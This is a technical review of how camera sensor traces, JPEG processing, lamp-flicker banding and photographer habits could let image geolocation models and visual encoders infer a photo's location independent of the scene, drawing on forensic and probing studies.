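# Camera and Photographer Signals in Image Geolocation: How Models Can Infer Place from Traces Other Than the Scene

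## What a photograph reveals about its origin besides the scene

Image geolocation means estimating where a photograph was taken using only the image. People do it with road signs, plants and buildings, and since the mid-2010s neural networks have done it for ordinary photographs from almost anywhere in the world. A photograph also carries information that does not come from the scene. The lens, the sensor and the phone's software leave patterns in the pixels, later compression and editing leave more, and photographers have habits in how they take pictures. If any of these correlate with particular countries in a model's training photographs, the model could infer the right country without recognising anything in the scene.

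Suppose two people with different phones each photograph a plain white wall, one in Mexico and one in Poland. The paint and daylight match, and neither picture shows anything else, so the scene gives a model almost no evidence of the country. The phones may give it much more. One lens darkens the corners more than the other, one phone renders white slightly warmer, and the two files are compressed by different amounts. These differences are enough to tell the pictures apart, but a model can use them to infer the country only if the first phone's patterns appeared more often with Mexico than with Poland in its training pictures. If both phones sell equally well in both countries, the differences don't help identify the country. If the two people swap phones, a model that relies on the phone will swap its answers and get both wrong.

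A photograph of a blank wall can also help forensic examiners identify the camera that took it. Every sensor has its own faint, fixed noise pattern. *PRNU-Bench* (2025), a test collection for camera identification, excludes uniform white images because they make this pattern easier to estimate than real scenes do. The pattern identifies only the individual device, so a model could use it to infer a location only after seeing other photographs with known locations from the same phone.

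Electric lighting can also leave a trace of location in a photograph. The mains supply alternates at 60 Hz in most of the Americas and at 50 Hz in the rest of the world, and lamps flicker in step with it. Many phone cameras expose a picture row by row, so the flicker can appear as faint horizontal bands whose spacing depends on the frequency. The algorithm in *Invisible Geo-Location Signature in a Single Image* (Wong, Hajj-Ahmad and Wu, 2018) subtracts trial waves at 50 Hz and 60 Hz from the picture and picks the frequency that leaves the columns of pixels more uniform. On simulated pictures, it dropped to random guessing once the bands had an amplitude of one grey level out of 256 or less, but on real indoor smartphone photographs it began to fail at an amplitude of about 10. *Electric power grid signatures may aid in image and video verification*, a University of Maryland news item about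 follow-up work, shows the bands in a photograph of a printed sheet of paper, which is nearly as plain as a white wall. The bands can therefore place even a nearly blank picture in the 50 Hz or the 60 Hz part of the world, which is enough to distinguish Mexico from Poland but not Poland from Germany. However, the algorithm was designed around the known shape of this signal, and a network trained on web photographs may never learn to detect it.

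Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* informally tested o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, on two pictures that showed very little of the scene. One was a close-up of a lawn in Michigan, and the other was a crop of brown water from the Mekong in Thailand. The model placed the lawn in the Pacific Northwest and the water in the Ganges, with the Mekong as its fourth guess. If the cameras left any clue to the country, it did not help o3 here. This is weak evidence, since it rests on two old pictures from one person. The model did cite traces of the camera when estimating a date. It dated a picture of a dormitory room to between 2000 and 2007, partly because of grain and colour noise typical of early phone cameras. The true date was around 2005.

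### How a model gets from pixels to a place

Most geolocation systems have two parts. The first is an encoder, a trained network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images that the encoder treats as alike get embeddings that lie close together. The second part predicts a location from the embedding.

One way to infer where a photograph was taken is to choose from a fixed list of places. *PlaNet* (Weyand, Kostrikov and Philbin, 2016) divides the earth's surface into cells, splitting any cell with more than 10,000 of its photographs and discarding those with fewer than 50. This leaves 26,263 cells, small in cities and large in thinly photographed regions. The network gives every cell a probability for each picture, and the most probable cell is its guess. A system that chooses among countries works the same way with a shorter list. On 2.3 million Flickr photographs,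 most with few or no location cues, the guess was correct at the scale of a country for 28.4% and at the scale of a city for 10.1%.

Other systems search for locations that match the picture. In *Pinpoint*, Chuzhoy, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder on Flickr photographs and street-view imagery to place pictures and GPS coordinates in one embedding space. Given a new picture, the system retrieves candidate locations near it in that space, then rescores them with evidence from places nearby. Older retrieval systems found the most similar photograph with a known location and copied its position. The camera could cause errors here, because two photographs may lie close together if they share a place or a phone, and the distance between them doesn't show which.

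Newer methods use vision-language models, which process images and text together. *Thinking with Map* (2026) describes these models as inspecting clues such as climate and architecture and reasoning from them to a location, and criticizes older methods for treating the whole image as one coupled feature. The criticism is fair, but it partly applies to the newer models too. An encoder usually processes the image before the model begins reasoning in words, and the reason the model gives for a guess may not be what produced it.

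Researchers usually test what information an embedding holds with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the output of a frozen encoder. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) trained probes to identify the camera's maker from the embedding alone. There were nine makers, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time, and a score well above that means the embedding holds information about the maker. The study also used a source-disjoint split, in which no photographer's pictures appeared in both the training and test images. Without one, a probe could score well by recognising a person's favourite subjects. A probe's success shows that the information is available, but not that any system uses it. A probe can also fail when the information is present, because the information may be encoded in a way too complex for a simple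 classifier to detect.

### Four sources in the pixels, and the text beside them

Scene content is whatever was in front of the lens, such as buildings, plants, signs, people and light. A camera trace is a pattern that a camera's sensor, lens, settings or built-in software left in the pixels. A processing trace comes from changes made after capture, such as compression, resizing, sharpening or editing. A photographer signal is a recurring feature that distinguishes one person's pictures, such as their choice of subject, framing, equipment or editing, or a visible credit.

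These categories overlap. A phone sharpens and compresses a picture before its owner sees the file, and Ramos and colleagues count compression and sharpening as processing wherever they happen. If someone has used the same camera for ten years, their photographer signal can consist largely of camera traces. Lamp flicker involves both the scene and the camera, because the light comes from the scene and the camera records its flicker as bands.

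Players of GeoGuessr, a game about placing Google Street View pictures on a map, deliberately use most of these sources. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes examples from a competitive player, Sam Patterson. Google used several generations of camera, and each country tends to have pictures from only one or two of them. In India, this camera trace gives the pictures a look that identifies the country. In Senegal, Montenegro and Albania, the software that stitched the panoramas left rifts in the sky, which is a processing trace. In Nigeria and Tunisia, a second car follows the camera car. The second car is part of the scene, but it appears only because of how Google collected the pictures.

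All three are dataset artefacts, regularities that come from how the images were collected rather than from what the labels describe. A holiday snapshot from Delhi lacks the look that identifies Street View images of India. A player who relies on that look is also using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the available data but is not what the task is meant to test. A shortcut is not always an artefact. If Mexicans really do buy more of one brand of phone, that is a fact about Mexico, but a model that names Mexico because of the phone is still using a shortcut.

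EXIF metadata consists of text fields stored in the image file beside the pixels, including the camera model, the exposure time and sometimes a GPS position. Anyone can delete or falsify these fields without changing the pixels, and an encoder that receives only pixels has no access to them. A chatbot with tools for opening files may be able to read them, so people suspect cheating when such a system guesses well. Patterson tested this by planting false GPS positions in his files and reminding o3 to read them. Willison (2025) reports that the model found coordinates in suburban Bangkok but rejected them after comparing them with the Andean coffee country in the picture.

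The usual precaution against a model reading metadata is to take a screenshot, which creates a new file without the original fields. Willison found that o3's guesses worked just as well on screenshots, and Astral Codex Ten's pictures were all re-saved screenshots. But a screenshot preserves camera traces such as darkened corners and colour rendering, and re-saving adds a processing trace of its own. The term "metadata labels" in Ramos and colleagues' work can be confusing, because it refers to the camera and processing settings behind an image. They look for traces of those settings in the pixels.

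### Training on pictures with no record of the camera

Most large training sets come from the web, and for most of their pictures nobody knows the camera or the photographer. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found EXIF fields on only about 40 million of the roughly two billion captioned web images in Re-LAION-2B. A model can still learn about cameras from images without these fields, because the pixels themselves contain traces of the camera. But without the fields, people cannot check whether one phone dominates the pictures from one country, or rebalance the set if it does.

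The training objective does not discourage a geolocation network from using camera traces. Training adjusts the network to reduce a measure of its error, and Stojnić and colleagues note that a model will exploit a predictive cue whether or not it fits the intended task. The error falls just as far whether the evidence for Mexico was the phone or a cactus. For PlaNet, Weyand and colleagues collected 126 million photographs from the web, labelled each with the GPS position in its EXIF fields, and filtered very little, so portraits, pets and plates of food stayed in. The network had to assign even these pictures to a geographic cell, and training favoured whatever made the correct cell more probable. Camera traces are probably most useful in such pictures, because the scene gives little evidence of location.

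Many systems start from an existing general-purpose encoder, and how it was trained affects whether it keeps camera traces. An encoder trained on category labels learns to sort pictures into classes of object, so a camera trace helps only if it correlates with some of those classes. Captions can name a city, a photographer or even a camera, so training on them can directly reward an encoder for keeping anything that correlates with place names.

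In one common method of training on images alone, the network sees two altered copies of each picture and learns to give them similar embeddings, while keeping them away from the embeddings of other pictures. A network trained this way can still rely on shortcuts. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) added a meaningless watermark, different for each image, to small pictures of clothes and objects. An encoder trained with SimCLR, a standard version of this method, kept the watermark, and reconstructions from its embeddings failed to preserve the structure of the original picture. The watermark was enough to match the two copies, so the network could do so while learning little about the clothes or objects. A camera trace is far fainter than a watermark, and blurring or recolouring the copies may destroy it before the network can use it. How much camera information such an encoder keeps therefore depends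 a good deal on which alterations its developers chose.

### Four links from camera to country

For a model to infer a country from a camera, four things have to be true together:

1. The trace survives in the pixels that reach the model, after whatever resizing and compression came before.
2. The encoder keeps the trace in the embedding.
3. The trace goes with place in the data from which the model learned.
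4. The model's answer depends on the trace, so that the same scene with a different trace would get a different answer.

The inference requires all four links. Even then, the answer may be wrong, because the third link concerns the training data, and a given photograph may be an exception, such as one taken by a Mexican tourist in Kraków.

Almost no single study tests the whole chain. Forensic measurements of sensors and lenses provide evidence about the first link, and probes provide evidence about the second. A successful probe also establishes the first link for the pictures it used. Neither method needs to involve place. Counting which cameras appear in which countries provides evidence about the third link and requires no model.

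Testing the fourth link requires an intervention in which the phone changes but the wall stays the same. Ramos and colleagues came close to this design with 730 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same object or scene taken with a smartphone and with an older digital camera, but they used the pairs to test image search, not location guesses. Stojnić and colleagues intervened on the training data instead. They recompressed training pictures so that the compression setting correlated with the object category to a chosen degree, which amounts to setting the third link by hand, and then measured the effect on the second and fourth links. Their categories were objects, so the results apply to countries only by analogy. Accuracy on ordinary photographs, which geolocation papers usually report, cannot isolate any of the links, because the scene and the phone may both point to the same country,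 as when a picture of a cactus is taken with a phone that is popular in Mexico.

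## What cameras and file processing leave in the pixels

A camera trace can help a model infer a country only if it remains in the image the model receives. Most traces begin as side effects of turning light into a file, so it helps to follow that process in a phone.

The lens passes less light to the corners than to the centre and bends straight lines near the edges of the frame. It also focuses each colour at a slightly different point, which leaves thin coloured fringes along sharp edges. A mosaic of tiny colour filters covers the sensor, usually repeating every two pixels in each direction, so each pixel measures only red, green or blue. The sensor adds random noise that changes with every shot. It also adds a fixed pattern, because some pixels respond to light slightly more strongly than others. Dust can leave faint spots that stay in the same place from one picture to the next.

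The phone's software then estimates the two colours missing at each pixel from the pixels around it. This step, called demosaicing, creates regular correlations between neighbouring pixels that depend on the manufacturer's formula. Noise reduction removes grain and some fine texture. Sharpening exaggerates edges and can leave narrow light and dark halos beside them. The software also adjusts brightness, contrast and colour, which gives pictures from the same phone a similar look.

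Finally, the phone compresses the picture, often as a JPEG. JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern. Coarser rounding makes a smaller file but loses more detail and can leave visible edges between blocks. *Evaluating Deep Learning and Traditional Approaches Used in Source Camera Identification* (Ozaman, 2025) notes that camera models and software versions often use different rounding tables. The rounding is therefore a trace of the camera or software that produced the file.

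Some of these traces, chiefly the sensor's fixed pattern and any dust on it, identify a single device. Others identify a camera model, because every phone of that model has the same lens design, demosaicing formula and default compression. Traces left after capture show how a file was handled. A messaging app that shrinks and recompresses every picture leaves similar marks on all of them, whichever phone took them, and may erase some of the phone's own marks.

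Millions of phones may share the traces of one phone model, so a geolocation network has many more chances to learn where those traces appear than it has with the traces of a single device.

### The fingerprint of one sensor

The best-known device trace is photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU, the fixed differences in how strongly a sensor's pixels respond to light. Nisar Bhat and Bianchi (2022), in *Investigating Inconsistencies in PRNU-Based Camera Identification*, give the standard model, which applies separately at every pixel:

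image = ideal image + (ideal image × fingerprint) + other noise

A fingerprint value of 0.01 means the pixel reads 1% too high. That error adds one grey level in a bright area with a value of 100, but only a tenth of a level in a dark area with a value of 10. A photograph of a white wall reveals the fingerprint well because the wall is bright everywhere and has little detail that an examiner could mistake for the pattern.

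One photograph rarely gives a clean fingerprint, so examiners combine many from the same phone. They run a noise-removing filter over each picture and subtract the result from the original. This noise residual contains the fingerprint, random noise and some scene detail. If W is a picture's residual and I its brightness, the usual estimate of the fingerprint at each pixel is the sum of W × I over all the pictures, divided by the sum of I², which gives bright pixels more weight. Random noise largely cancels because it changes between shots, while the fingerprint stays the same. If the noise in one picture is about 5 grey levels and the fingerprint contributes 1, combining 100 equally bright pictures reduces the noise to about 0.5 and leaves the fingerprint at 1.

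To test a new photograph, the examiner measures how closely its residual correlates with the estimated fingerprint. The examiner can also compare the residuals of two photographs directly to test whether one device took both. Nisar Bhat and Bianchi did this, setting the threshold so that unrelated sensors should exceed it about once in a million comparisons. The threshold can be very low because photographs have so many pixels. The correlation between unrelated patterns varies around zero by roughly one divided by the square root of the number of pixels, which is about 0.0003 for a 12-megapixel photograph. The one-in-a-million threshold is then about 0.0014.

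### When phones of one model resemble each other

On older test collections, PRNU matching produced very few false matches, and it has been used as evidence in court. It is less reliable on newer phones, which process pictures heavily by merging exposures, combining neighbouring pixels in low light and blurring backgrounds for portraits. Phones of the same model probably do this in nearly the same way, which can add a shared pattern, called a non-unique artefact, to their pictures. Nisar Bhat and Bianchi model these artefacts as an extra term added to some pictures but not others.

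They tested this on 4,643 photographs from 67 Flickr users with seven Samsung, Huawei and Xiaomi phone models, treating each user as a separate device. If their model of the artefact is right, two photographs from different phones should match falsely only when both contain it. The Samsung S10e results fit this prediction almost perfectly. Of 350 photographs from five phones, 118 had false matches, and 99.81% of the cross-phone pairs among those 118 matched. For the Huawei Mate 20 Pro at 20 megapixels, 413 of 490 photographs had at least one false match, but only 10.5% of the pairs among them matched. The paper suggests that different shooting modes may leave different artefacts, which is plausible but untested. The two Huawei models had no false matches at their highest resolution, and only two Redmi Note 7 photographs were affected.

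A classifier could also detect the artefact without a reference fingerprint. It used only statistics about how neighbouring pixels depend on each other, and correctly identified 98.8% of affected test photographs and all the unaffected ones. The paper doesn't describe separating the training and test pictures by phone, so the classifier may have succeeded partly by recognising individual phones. It also had to be trained on the exact camera model.

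A shared artefact is a serious problem for an examiner because it can link a photograph to the wrong person's phone. But it may be more useful than a true fingerprint to a model inferring location, since it links pictures from unrelated people who bought the same type of phone.

### Naming the camera model with a neural network

*First Steps Toward Camera Model Identification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bondi, Baroffio and colleagues, 2016) showed that a network can learn camera-model traces without anyone describing them in advance. The researchers trained and tested a small network on 64 × 64 pixel patches from a collection of more than 13,000 photographs taken with 18 camera models. Because several cameras had photographed the same scenes, the researchers could test on scenes and individual devices absent from training. The network identified the correct model for over 93% of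 single patches, compared with about 6% for random guessing. Most of the confusion was between two Sony cameras, which it identified correctly only 63.5% and 56.0% of the time.

The network's features also worked for camera models that were not in its training data. The researchers collected 20 Flickr photographs from each of ten new models and trained simple classifiers on the output of the unchanged network. With ten photographs per model for training and ten for testing, accuracy was again 93%. The network had therefore learned something general about how camera models differ. However, a preliminary analysis found that the method did not carry over directly to telling apart two cameras of the same model.

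A more recent but very small comparison by Ozaman gave much lower scores. It tested three methods on four phones: a Redmi Note 10S, a Samsung Galaxy S24, an iPhone 13 Pro Max and an iPhone 17 Pro. A classifier using JPEG-style block statistics was right 90% of the time, a simplified PRNU method 71%, and a small neural network 29%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The published fractions are consistent with a test set of 21 photographs, in which one more error would lower a score by nearly five percentage points. The two Android phones saved JPEGs and the iPhones used a different format, which may have helped the first method. These figures show roughly how a simple implementation performs on recent phones, but not how well the best current methods work.

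Bondi and colleagues gave their neural network small patches cut from full-size photographs, so every pixel kept its original relation to its neighbours. Ozaman shrank each whole photograph to 128 × 128 pixels, which averages away much of the fine pattern. Ozaman's poor result may have had other causes, because the network had so little training data. The difference between cropping and shrinking still matters for geolocation, because the encoder usually receives the whole scene at a reduced size.

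### What remains after an encoder shrinks the picture

Many encoders accept images only a few hundred pixels wide. A typical 12-megapixel phone photograph is 4032 × 3024 pixels. Reducing its short side to 336 pixels shrinks it ninefold in each direction, to 448 × 336, so each new pixel averages about 81 old ones. Averaging 81 independent values reduces their random variation by a factor of nine, the square root of 81. A fingerprint that contributed one grey level before resizing therefore contributes about 0.11 afterward.

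Other independent noise falls by the same factor, so averaging alone doesn't weaken the fingerprint relative to that noise. But the smaller picture has 81 times fewer pixels to compare, which raises the matching threshold ninefold, from about 0.0014 to 0.012. If the program stores the result in whole grey levels, rounding adds a typical error of about 0.29 levels, more than twice the remaining fingerprint. Saving the picture again as a JPEG can remove more of the fingerprint.

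Real photographs will differ from this calculation. Demosaicing and noise reduction make neighbouring pixels partly alike, so the fingerprint may fall by less than a factor of nine. An examiner who knew the scale could shrink the reference fingerprint and compare the two at the smaller size. But a geolocation encoder has no reference, and its training set usually contains only a few pictures from any one phone. Device fingerprints therefore probably contribute little at this input size, although a photographer with thousands of pictures in the training set could be an exception.

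The effect on other traces depends mostly on their width:

| Trace | What it identifies | Width in the original | Width after ninefold shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fingerprint | One device | 1 pixel | Averaged with about 80 others |
| Demosaicing pattern | Camera model | 2 pixels | 0.2 pixels |
| Sharpening halo | Camera model or editing | A few pixels | Usually under 1 pixel |
| JPEG block from the camera | Camera model or file handling | 8 pixels | 0.9 pixels |
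| Darkened corners | Lens design | Most of the frame | Most of the frame |
| Colour and contrast | Camera model or editing | Whole frame | Whole frame |

Some model-level traces therefore survive no better than a fingerprint. The demosaicing pattern repeats every two pixels, so ninefold shrinking should remove nearly all of it. Bondi and colleagues' network may have relied partly on this pattern. Darkened corners and colour rendering lose almost nothing because they extend across the frame, but they are easier to confuse with the scene. A yellowish picture might come from a phone that renders white warmly or from a room with yellow lamps.

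Processing traces may also survive better because they can be added after most of the shrinking has happened. Suppose a website reduces the same photograph to 1024 × 768 and saves it as a new JPEG. The encoder then needs to shrink it only 2.3-fold, so each new 8-pixel block is about 3.5 pixels wide when it reaches the network. The website's compression should therefore be much easier to detect than the phone's. A system that cuts a large photograph into tiles and encodes each one separately would also preserve more fine detail. These are inferences from the geometry, and probing an encoder's embeddings is necessary to find out which traces it keeps.

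### Mains flicker as a clue to the region

Most of these traces have no physical connection to a place. An exception is flicker from electric lamps, which depends on the frequency of the local power supply.

A lamp brightens twice during each mains cycle, so it flickers 100 times a second on a 50 Hz supply and 120 times on a 60 Hz supply. A phone with a rolling shutter reads its sensor row by row, so this flicker can appear as light and dark bands across the photograph. If reading all the rows takes 30 milliseconds, the phone records 3.0 cycles of flicker under 50 Hz mains and 3.6 under 60 Hz. In a photograph 3,024 rows high, the bands repeat every 1,008 rows at 50 Hz and every 840 at 60 Hz. Ninefold shrinking reduces these spacings to 112 and about 93 rows, so the bands should survive it far better than a sensor fingerprint, as long as they were strong enough to begin with.

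However, the number of bands alone does not determine the frequency. A slower phone that took 36 milliseconds to read its rows would also record 3.6 cycles under 50 Hz lamps. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing the readout time or inferring it from the phone's other traces. Conversely, Hajj-Ahmad, Berkovich and Wu (2016), in *Exploiting Power Signatures for Camera Forensics*, used the flicker in a video to characterise the camera that recorded it.

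The 2018 algorithm from Wong and colleagues subtracts trial waves at 50 Hz and 60 Hz from a picture, trying different strengths and starting points for each. It compares the results by entropy, a measure of how widely the brightness values are spread, in several columns. On an evenly lit wall, the values in a column would be nearly equal without flicker, so subtracting the right wave should reduce their spread.

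The researchers made simulated pictures by adding waves to ordinary images, and the algorithm succeeded more often on these as the flicker grew stronger. Real indoor phone pictures were harder. The algorithm needed at least eight columns to work reliably, and it began to fail when the researchers lowered the exposure setting by one step, which weakened the bands. A simple model that added the wave to the scene worked better on real pictures than one that multiplied the two, although the theory favoured multiplication when there was no overall shift in brightness. The researchers concluded that they still had to close the gap between simulated and real images.

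The flicker signal in a still photograph is very short and very faint, according to *Micro Signal Extraction and Analytics* (Wong, 2017), the dissertation that preceded this algorithm. Audio and video methods need several seconds of recording for one frequency estimate, according to the University of Maryland, while a 30-millisecond readout captures only three or four cycles of light. Over that time, the two frequencies differ by little more than half a band, and a window blind or a shadow could easily hide the difference.

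Many photographs contain no usable flicker. Daylight doesn't flicker with the mains, and some lamps don't flicker in a useful way. *Hypertemporal Imaging of NYC Grid Dynamics* (2016) lists incandescent, halogen and some LED lamps among those that flicker at 120 Hz in the United States, but notes that modern fluorescent lamps flicker at 5,000 to 40,000 Hz because of their electronic controls. The bands also disappear if each row collects light for exactly one hundredth of a second under 50 Hz mains, because every row then receives one complete flicker cycle.

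The 2018 algorithm had to choose between 50 and 60 Hz, so it would assign even a photo of a sunlit beach, which has no mains flicker, to a region that uses one of those frequencies. Choi, Wong and colleagues (2022), in *Invisible Geolocation Signature Extraction From a Single Image*, addressed this by first testing whether a picture contains mains flicker, and only then whether the frequency is 50 or 60 Hz.

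Methods that infer mains frequency from lamp flicker in video can mistake an effect of the frame rate for flicker. Small changes in brightness between frames repeat at the video's frame rate, and multiples of that rate can coincide with the flicker rate of lamps. At 25 frames per second, the fourth multiple is 100 Hz, the rate at which lamps flicker on 50 Hz mains. At 30 frames per second, it is 120 Hz, which matches 60 Hz mains. *Frame Rate, Not the Grid* (Wyton and Rehman, 2026) analysed 346 clips at common frame rates and found that the frame rate predicted the method's answer every time. The sample included AI-generated videos, which contain no flicker recorded from real lamps.

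In controlled simulations, Wyton and Rehman found that the method usually identified the correct frequency when real flicker was present, but returned a high-confidence result even when there was none. A single photograph has no frame rate, so it can't produce this error. But the study shows that an apparent sign of the power grid can come from the recording equipment. Frame rates could make a faulty method look accurate, because television traditionally used 25 frames per second in 50 Hz countries and about 30 in 60 Hz countries.

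### From forensic methods to general models

Forensic methods start with information that a geolocation model lacks. An examiner matching a sensor has a fingerprint built from many photographs taken with a known phone. Bondi and colleagues told their network which camera had taken each training patch. Wong and colleagues gave their algorithm the shape of the flicker and only two frequencies to choose from. They also considered a more general technique that tries to separate independent signals in the red, green and blue channels, but it had limited success, partly because it didn't use the flicker's known shape.

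A network trained to predict locations gets no such help. It will learn a camera trace only if the trace reduces its errors during training, and road signs or vegetation may reduce them much more easily. So even a 93% success rate at identifying camera models from small patches is weak evidence that a geolocation model uses camera traces. A forensic method's failure doesn't rule that out either. An examiner needs enough evidence to identify one phone or camera model, whereas a network trained on millions of photographs could gain a little accuracy by combining faint differences in colour, corner shading and compression, none of which would identify a camera alone.

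## What trained encoders retain about the camera

General-purpose encoders, unlike forensic networks, usually train without labels that name the camera. Ramos and colleagues tested what 47 of these encoders retain about the camera. They kept every encoder frozen, meaning they did not train it further, and used only its embeddings.

The encoders fall into three groups. Eleven were trained on category labels, such as the names of animals and vehicles. Twelve, including several versions of Meta's DINOv2, were trained on images alone. The other 24 were trained on image–caption pairs to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. The best known of these is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021.

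The groups differ in more than their training method. All the caption-trained encoders used very large web collections, while eight of the twelve image-only encoders used ImageNet-1k, a set of about 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 categories. A gap between two groups could therefore come from the data or the network design, and the comparison alone isn't enough to determine which.

### Traces of file processing

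Processing traces are the easiest to study, because researchers can add them to any picture. Ramos and colleagues used ImageNet and iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, and processed each training picture with a randomly chosen setting. The options were six JPEG settings, three sharpening strengths, three sizes (half, original and double) and four interpolation methods, which are formulas for calculating new pixels when a picture is resized. The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict the setting from the picture's embedding.

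Random assignment removes any link between the setting and the subject. A photo of a dog is as likely to get heavy compression as light, so recognising the dog doesn't help the probe predict the setting.

On ImageNet, the probe identified compression, sharpening and resizing with over 80% accuracy when it used the best caption-trained encoders. Guessing would give 16.7% for compression and 33.3% for the other two. Interpolation was the hardest to identify, but the best encoders still scored well above the 25% chance level. Some label-trained encoders also scored high, mostly those with the ConvNeXt design. Image-only encoders generally scored lowest.

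Not all of these traces are faint. The sharpening formula was:

sharpened = α × original + (1 − α) × blurred

At the strongest setting, α was 4, so a pixel 2 grey levels brighter than its blurred surroundings would end up 8 levels brighter, which a person might well notice. The difference between JPEG quality 85 and 95 is much harder to see, so the compression result is more impressive.

These tests also make the traces more likely to survive. Most ImageNet pictures are only a few hundred pixels wide, so an encoder shrinks them little after the researchers have processed them. The 80% figures are therefore better evidence about the traces a website or messaging app leaves than about those a phone leaves.

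### Why the subject can pass for the camera

Researchers cannot randomly assign a camera to a photograph that has already been taken, so Ramos and colleagues needed photographs whose cameras were known. They built FlickrExif, a collection of 356,459 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, taken from January 2000 to August 2024, with their EXIF fields. These fields provide the labels for training and scoring the camera probes.

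Such a collection can mislead a probe because people use different cameras and settings for different subjects. Photographers often raise the ISO, the setting for the sensor's sensitivity to light, when they shoot at night. A probe could then predict a high ISO just by recognising a dark sky, without using any trace of the sensor. Similarly, it could predict a long lens by recognising a bird. On their project page, Ramos and colleagues give the example of a wedding photographer who takes 1,000 pictures in one day with similar settings. A probe trained on those pictures might learn to recognise weddings.

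As one of four precautions, the researchers accepted at most 10 pictures per user per month so that a few prolific people could not dominate the dataset. Even so, someone active for all 296 months could contribute 2,960 pictures.

The second precaution was a source-disjoint split, with no photographer in both the training and test sets. The third was to balance the classes. For most properties, the researchers used only values with at least 5,000 pictures, set aside 500 for testing, and cut the training set so that every value had the same number of pictures. Without this step, a probe that always predicted "Canon" might look accurate because Canon cameras are common on Flickr.

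The first three precautions would not remove the effect of habits that many photographers share. If bird photographers generally prefer Canon, a bird picture by a new photographer is still more likely to come from a Canon camera. The fourth precaution was therefore to hide most of the scene.

### A border about three pixels wide

In the corrected version of their study, Ramos and colleagues crop each picture to the encoder's input size and then mask the central 95% of its area. On an input of 224 × 224 pixels, the most common size among the 47 encoders, this leaves a border less than three pixels wide.

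To check the mask, the researchers measured how well the encoders could still identify ImageNet categories. At 95% masking, the encoders could no longer identify them successfully.

Masking after the crop turned out to be important. In the original conference version, Ramos and colleagues masked 90% of the picture before the encoder's usual cropping, leaving a border of about 2.6% on each side. Some encoders shrink a picture to 256 pixels on its short side and then keep the central 224. That cuts 6.25% from each side, enough to remove the whole visible border. CLIP shrinks the short side directly to its input size, which preserves the strips at the top and bottom of a landscape picture. They make up about 5% of the cropped square, which fits the researchers' remark that 90% masking in the old procedure is equivalent to 95% in the new one.

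The correction changed one finding. Under the old procedure, image-only encoders seemed to retain very little information about the camera. Under the new one, they score well above chance, and on some properties an image-only encoder scores best. The old scores were probably low because several of these encoders had received little or nothing except the mask.

The three-pixel border could still reveal something about the scene. It is too thin to show what kind of dog is in the picture, but pale blue along the top and green along the bottom would suggest a sunny field, and a border that is almost black all the way round would suggest a night scene. These clues can help predict exposure or ISO. It's less obvious how they would help identify the camera's maker. A probe trained only on the border's average colours would be a useful comparison, but the study does not report one.

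The border also contains information about the lens, because corner darkening and coloured fringes are strongest near the edges of the frame. This is a real camera trace, so it doesn't invalidate the test, but the mask may favour lenses over sensors and software. Landscape pictures are slightly more complicated because their top and bottom strips come from the true edge of the photograph, while the side strips come from further in.

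### How well the probes identified cameras

With the corrected mask, a probe identified the camera maker with more than 20% accuracy for every caption-trained encoder, against a chance level of 11.11%. Accuracy exceeded 25% for many of these encoders and 30% for some. Some label-trained encoders fell below 20%, and no image-only encoder exceeded 30%.

Out of 90 photographs divided equally among the nine makers, guessing would get 10 right. A probe with 20% accuracy would get 18 right and one with 30% would get 27, so both would still be wrong about most photographs. But the improvement over guessing is far too large to be luck. Even with only 500 test pictures, the sampling error around a score of 20% would be roughly two percentage points.

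The other results depend on how different the cameras are. The last three rows of this table come from the conference version, whose masking was effectively the same for CLIP and similar encoders:

| What the probe had to identify | Number of options | Chance | Accuracy on masked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | 9 | 11.1% | Over 20% for every caption-trained encoder, over 30% for some |
| Smartphone or other camera | 2 | 50% | Over 70% for most caption-trained encoders |
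| Camera model | 88 | 1.1% | Under 10% |
| Smartphone model | 12 | 8.3% | Under 20% |

All twelve smartphone models are iPhones, from the iPhone 6 to the iPhone 13 Pro, because only these had enough pictures. The low score therefore means that iPhones are hard to distinguish from each other using a thin border of the image. It does not show whether an encoder could distinguish an iPhone from a Xiaomi phone, which would be more relevant to guessing a country.

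Some of the labels also reflect things other than the camera's make or model. One of the nine makers is "Olympus Optical Co., Ltd.", a name that Olympus gave up in 2003, so this class consists of early digital cameras. A probe could partly identify it by the look of old pictures rather than by anything particular to Olympus. One of the 88 "camera models" is a Kodak film scanner, so its pictures may carry traces of film and scanning as well as of the camera that exposed the film.

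Accuracy rises when the researchers remove the mask. Ramos and colleagues attribute this to correlations between subjects and cameras, which is probably right, but accuracy may also rise because the full picture has twenty times as many pixels in which a camera trace could appear. The masked score may understate how much an encoder retains about the camera, and the unmasked score probably overstates it.

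A smaller test controlled for the subject without masking. It used ImageNet-ES, an existing dataset of ImageNet pictures photographed again under different camera settings, so the setting should be hard to guess from the subject. Probes had to choose among four values each for aperture, ISO and shutter speed, and they scored well above the 25% chance level with encoders from all three groups. However, the ISO settings ran from 200 to 12,800, compared with 50 to 3,200 in FlickrExif, and the difference may be plainly visible at such extremes.

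### Whether pictures from similar cameras lie together

A probe can find information that has hardly any influence on the embedding as a whole. To see how much the camera affects which pictures count as similar, Ramos and colleagues took each FlickrExif picture as a query and found the k other pictures with the closest embeddings. They then counted how many of these neighbours came from the same type of camera as the query, either a smartphone or a conventional digital camera. The published results cover a high-scoring and a low-scoring encoder from each group:

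| Encoder | Training | k = 10 | k = 25 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336 | Captions | 70.0% | 69.1% | 67.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Captions | 59.0% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Labels | 57.1% | 55.8% | 55.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | Labels | 53.1% | 53.0% | 52.4% |
| MoCo v3 ViT-B | Images alone | 58.3% | 56.3% | 54.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | Images alone | 54.1% | 53.7% | 53.0% |

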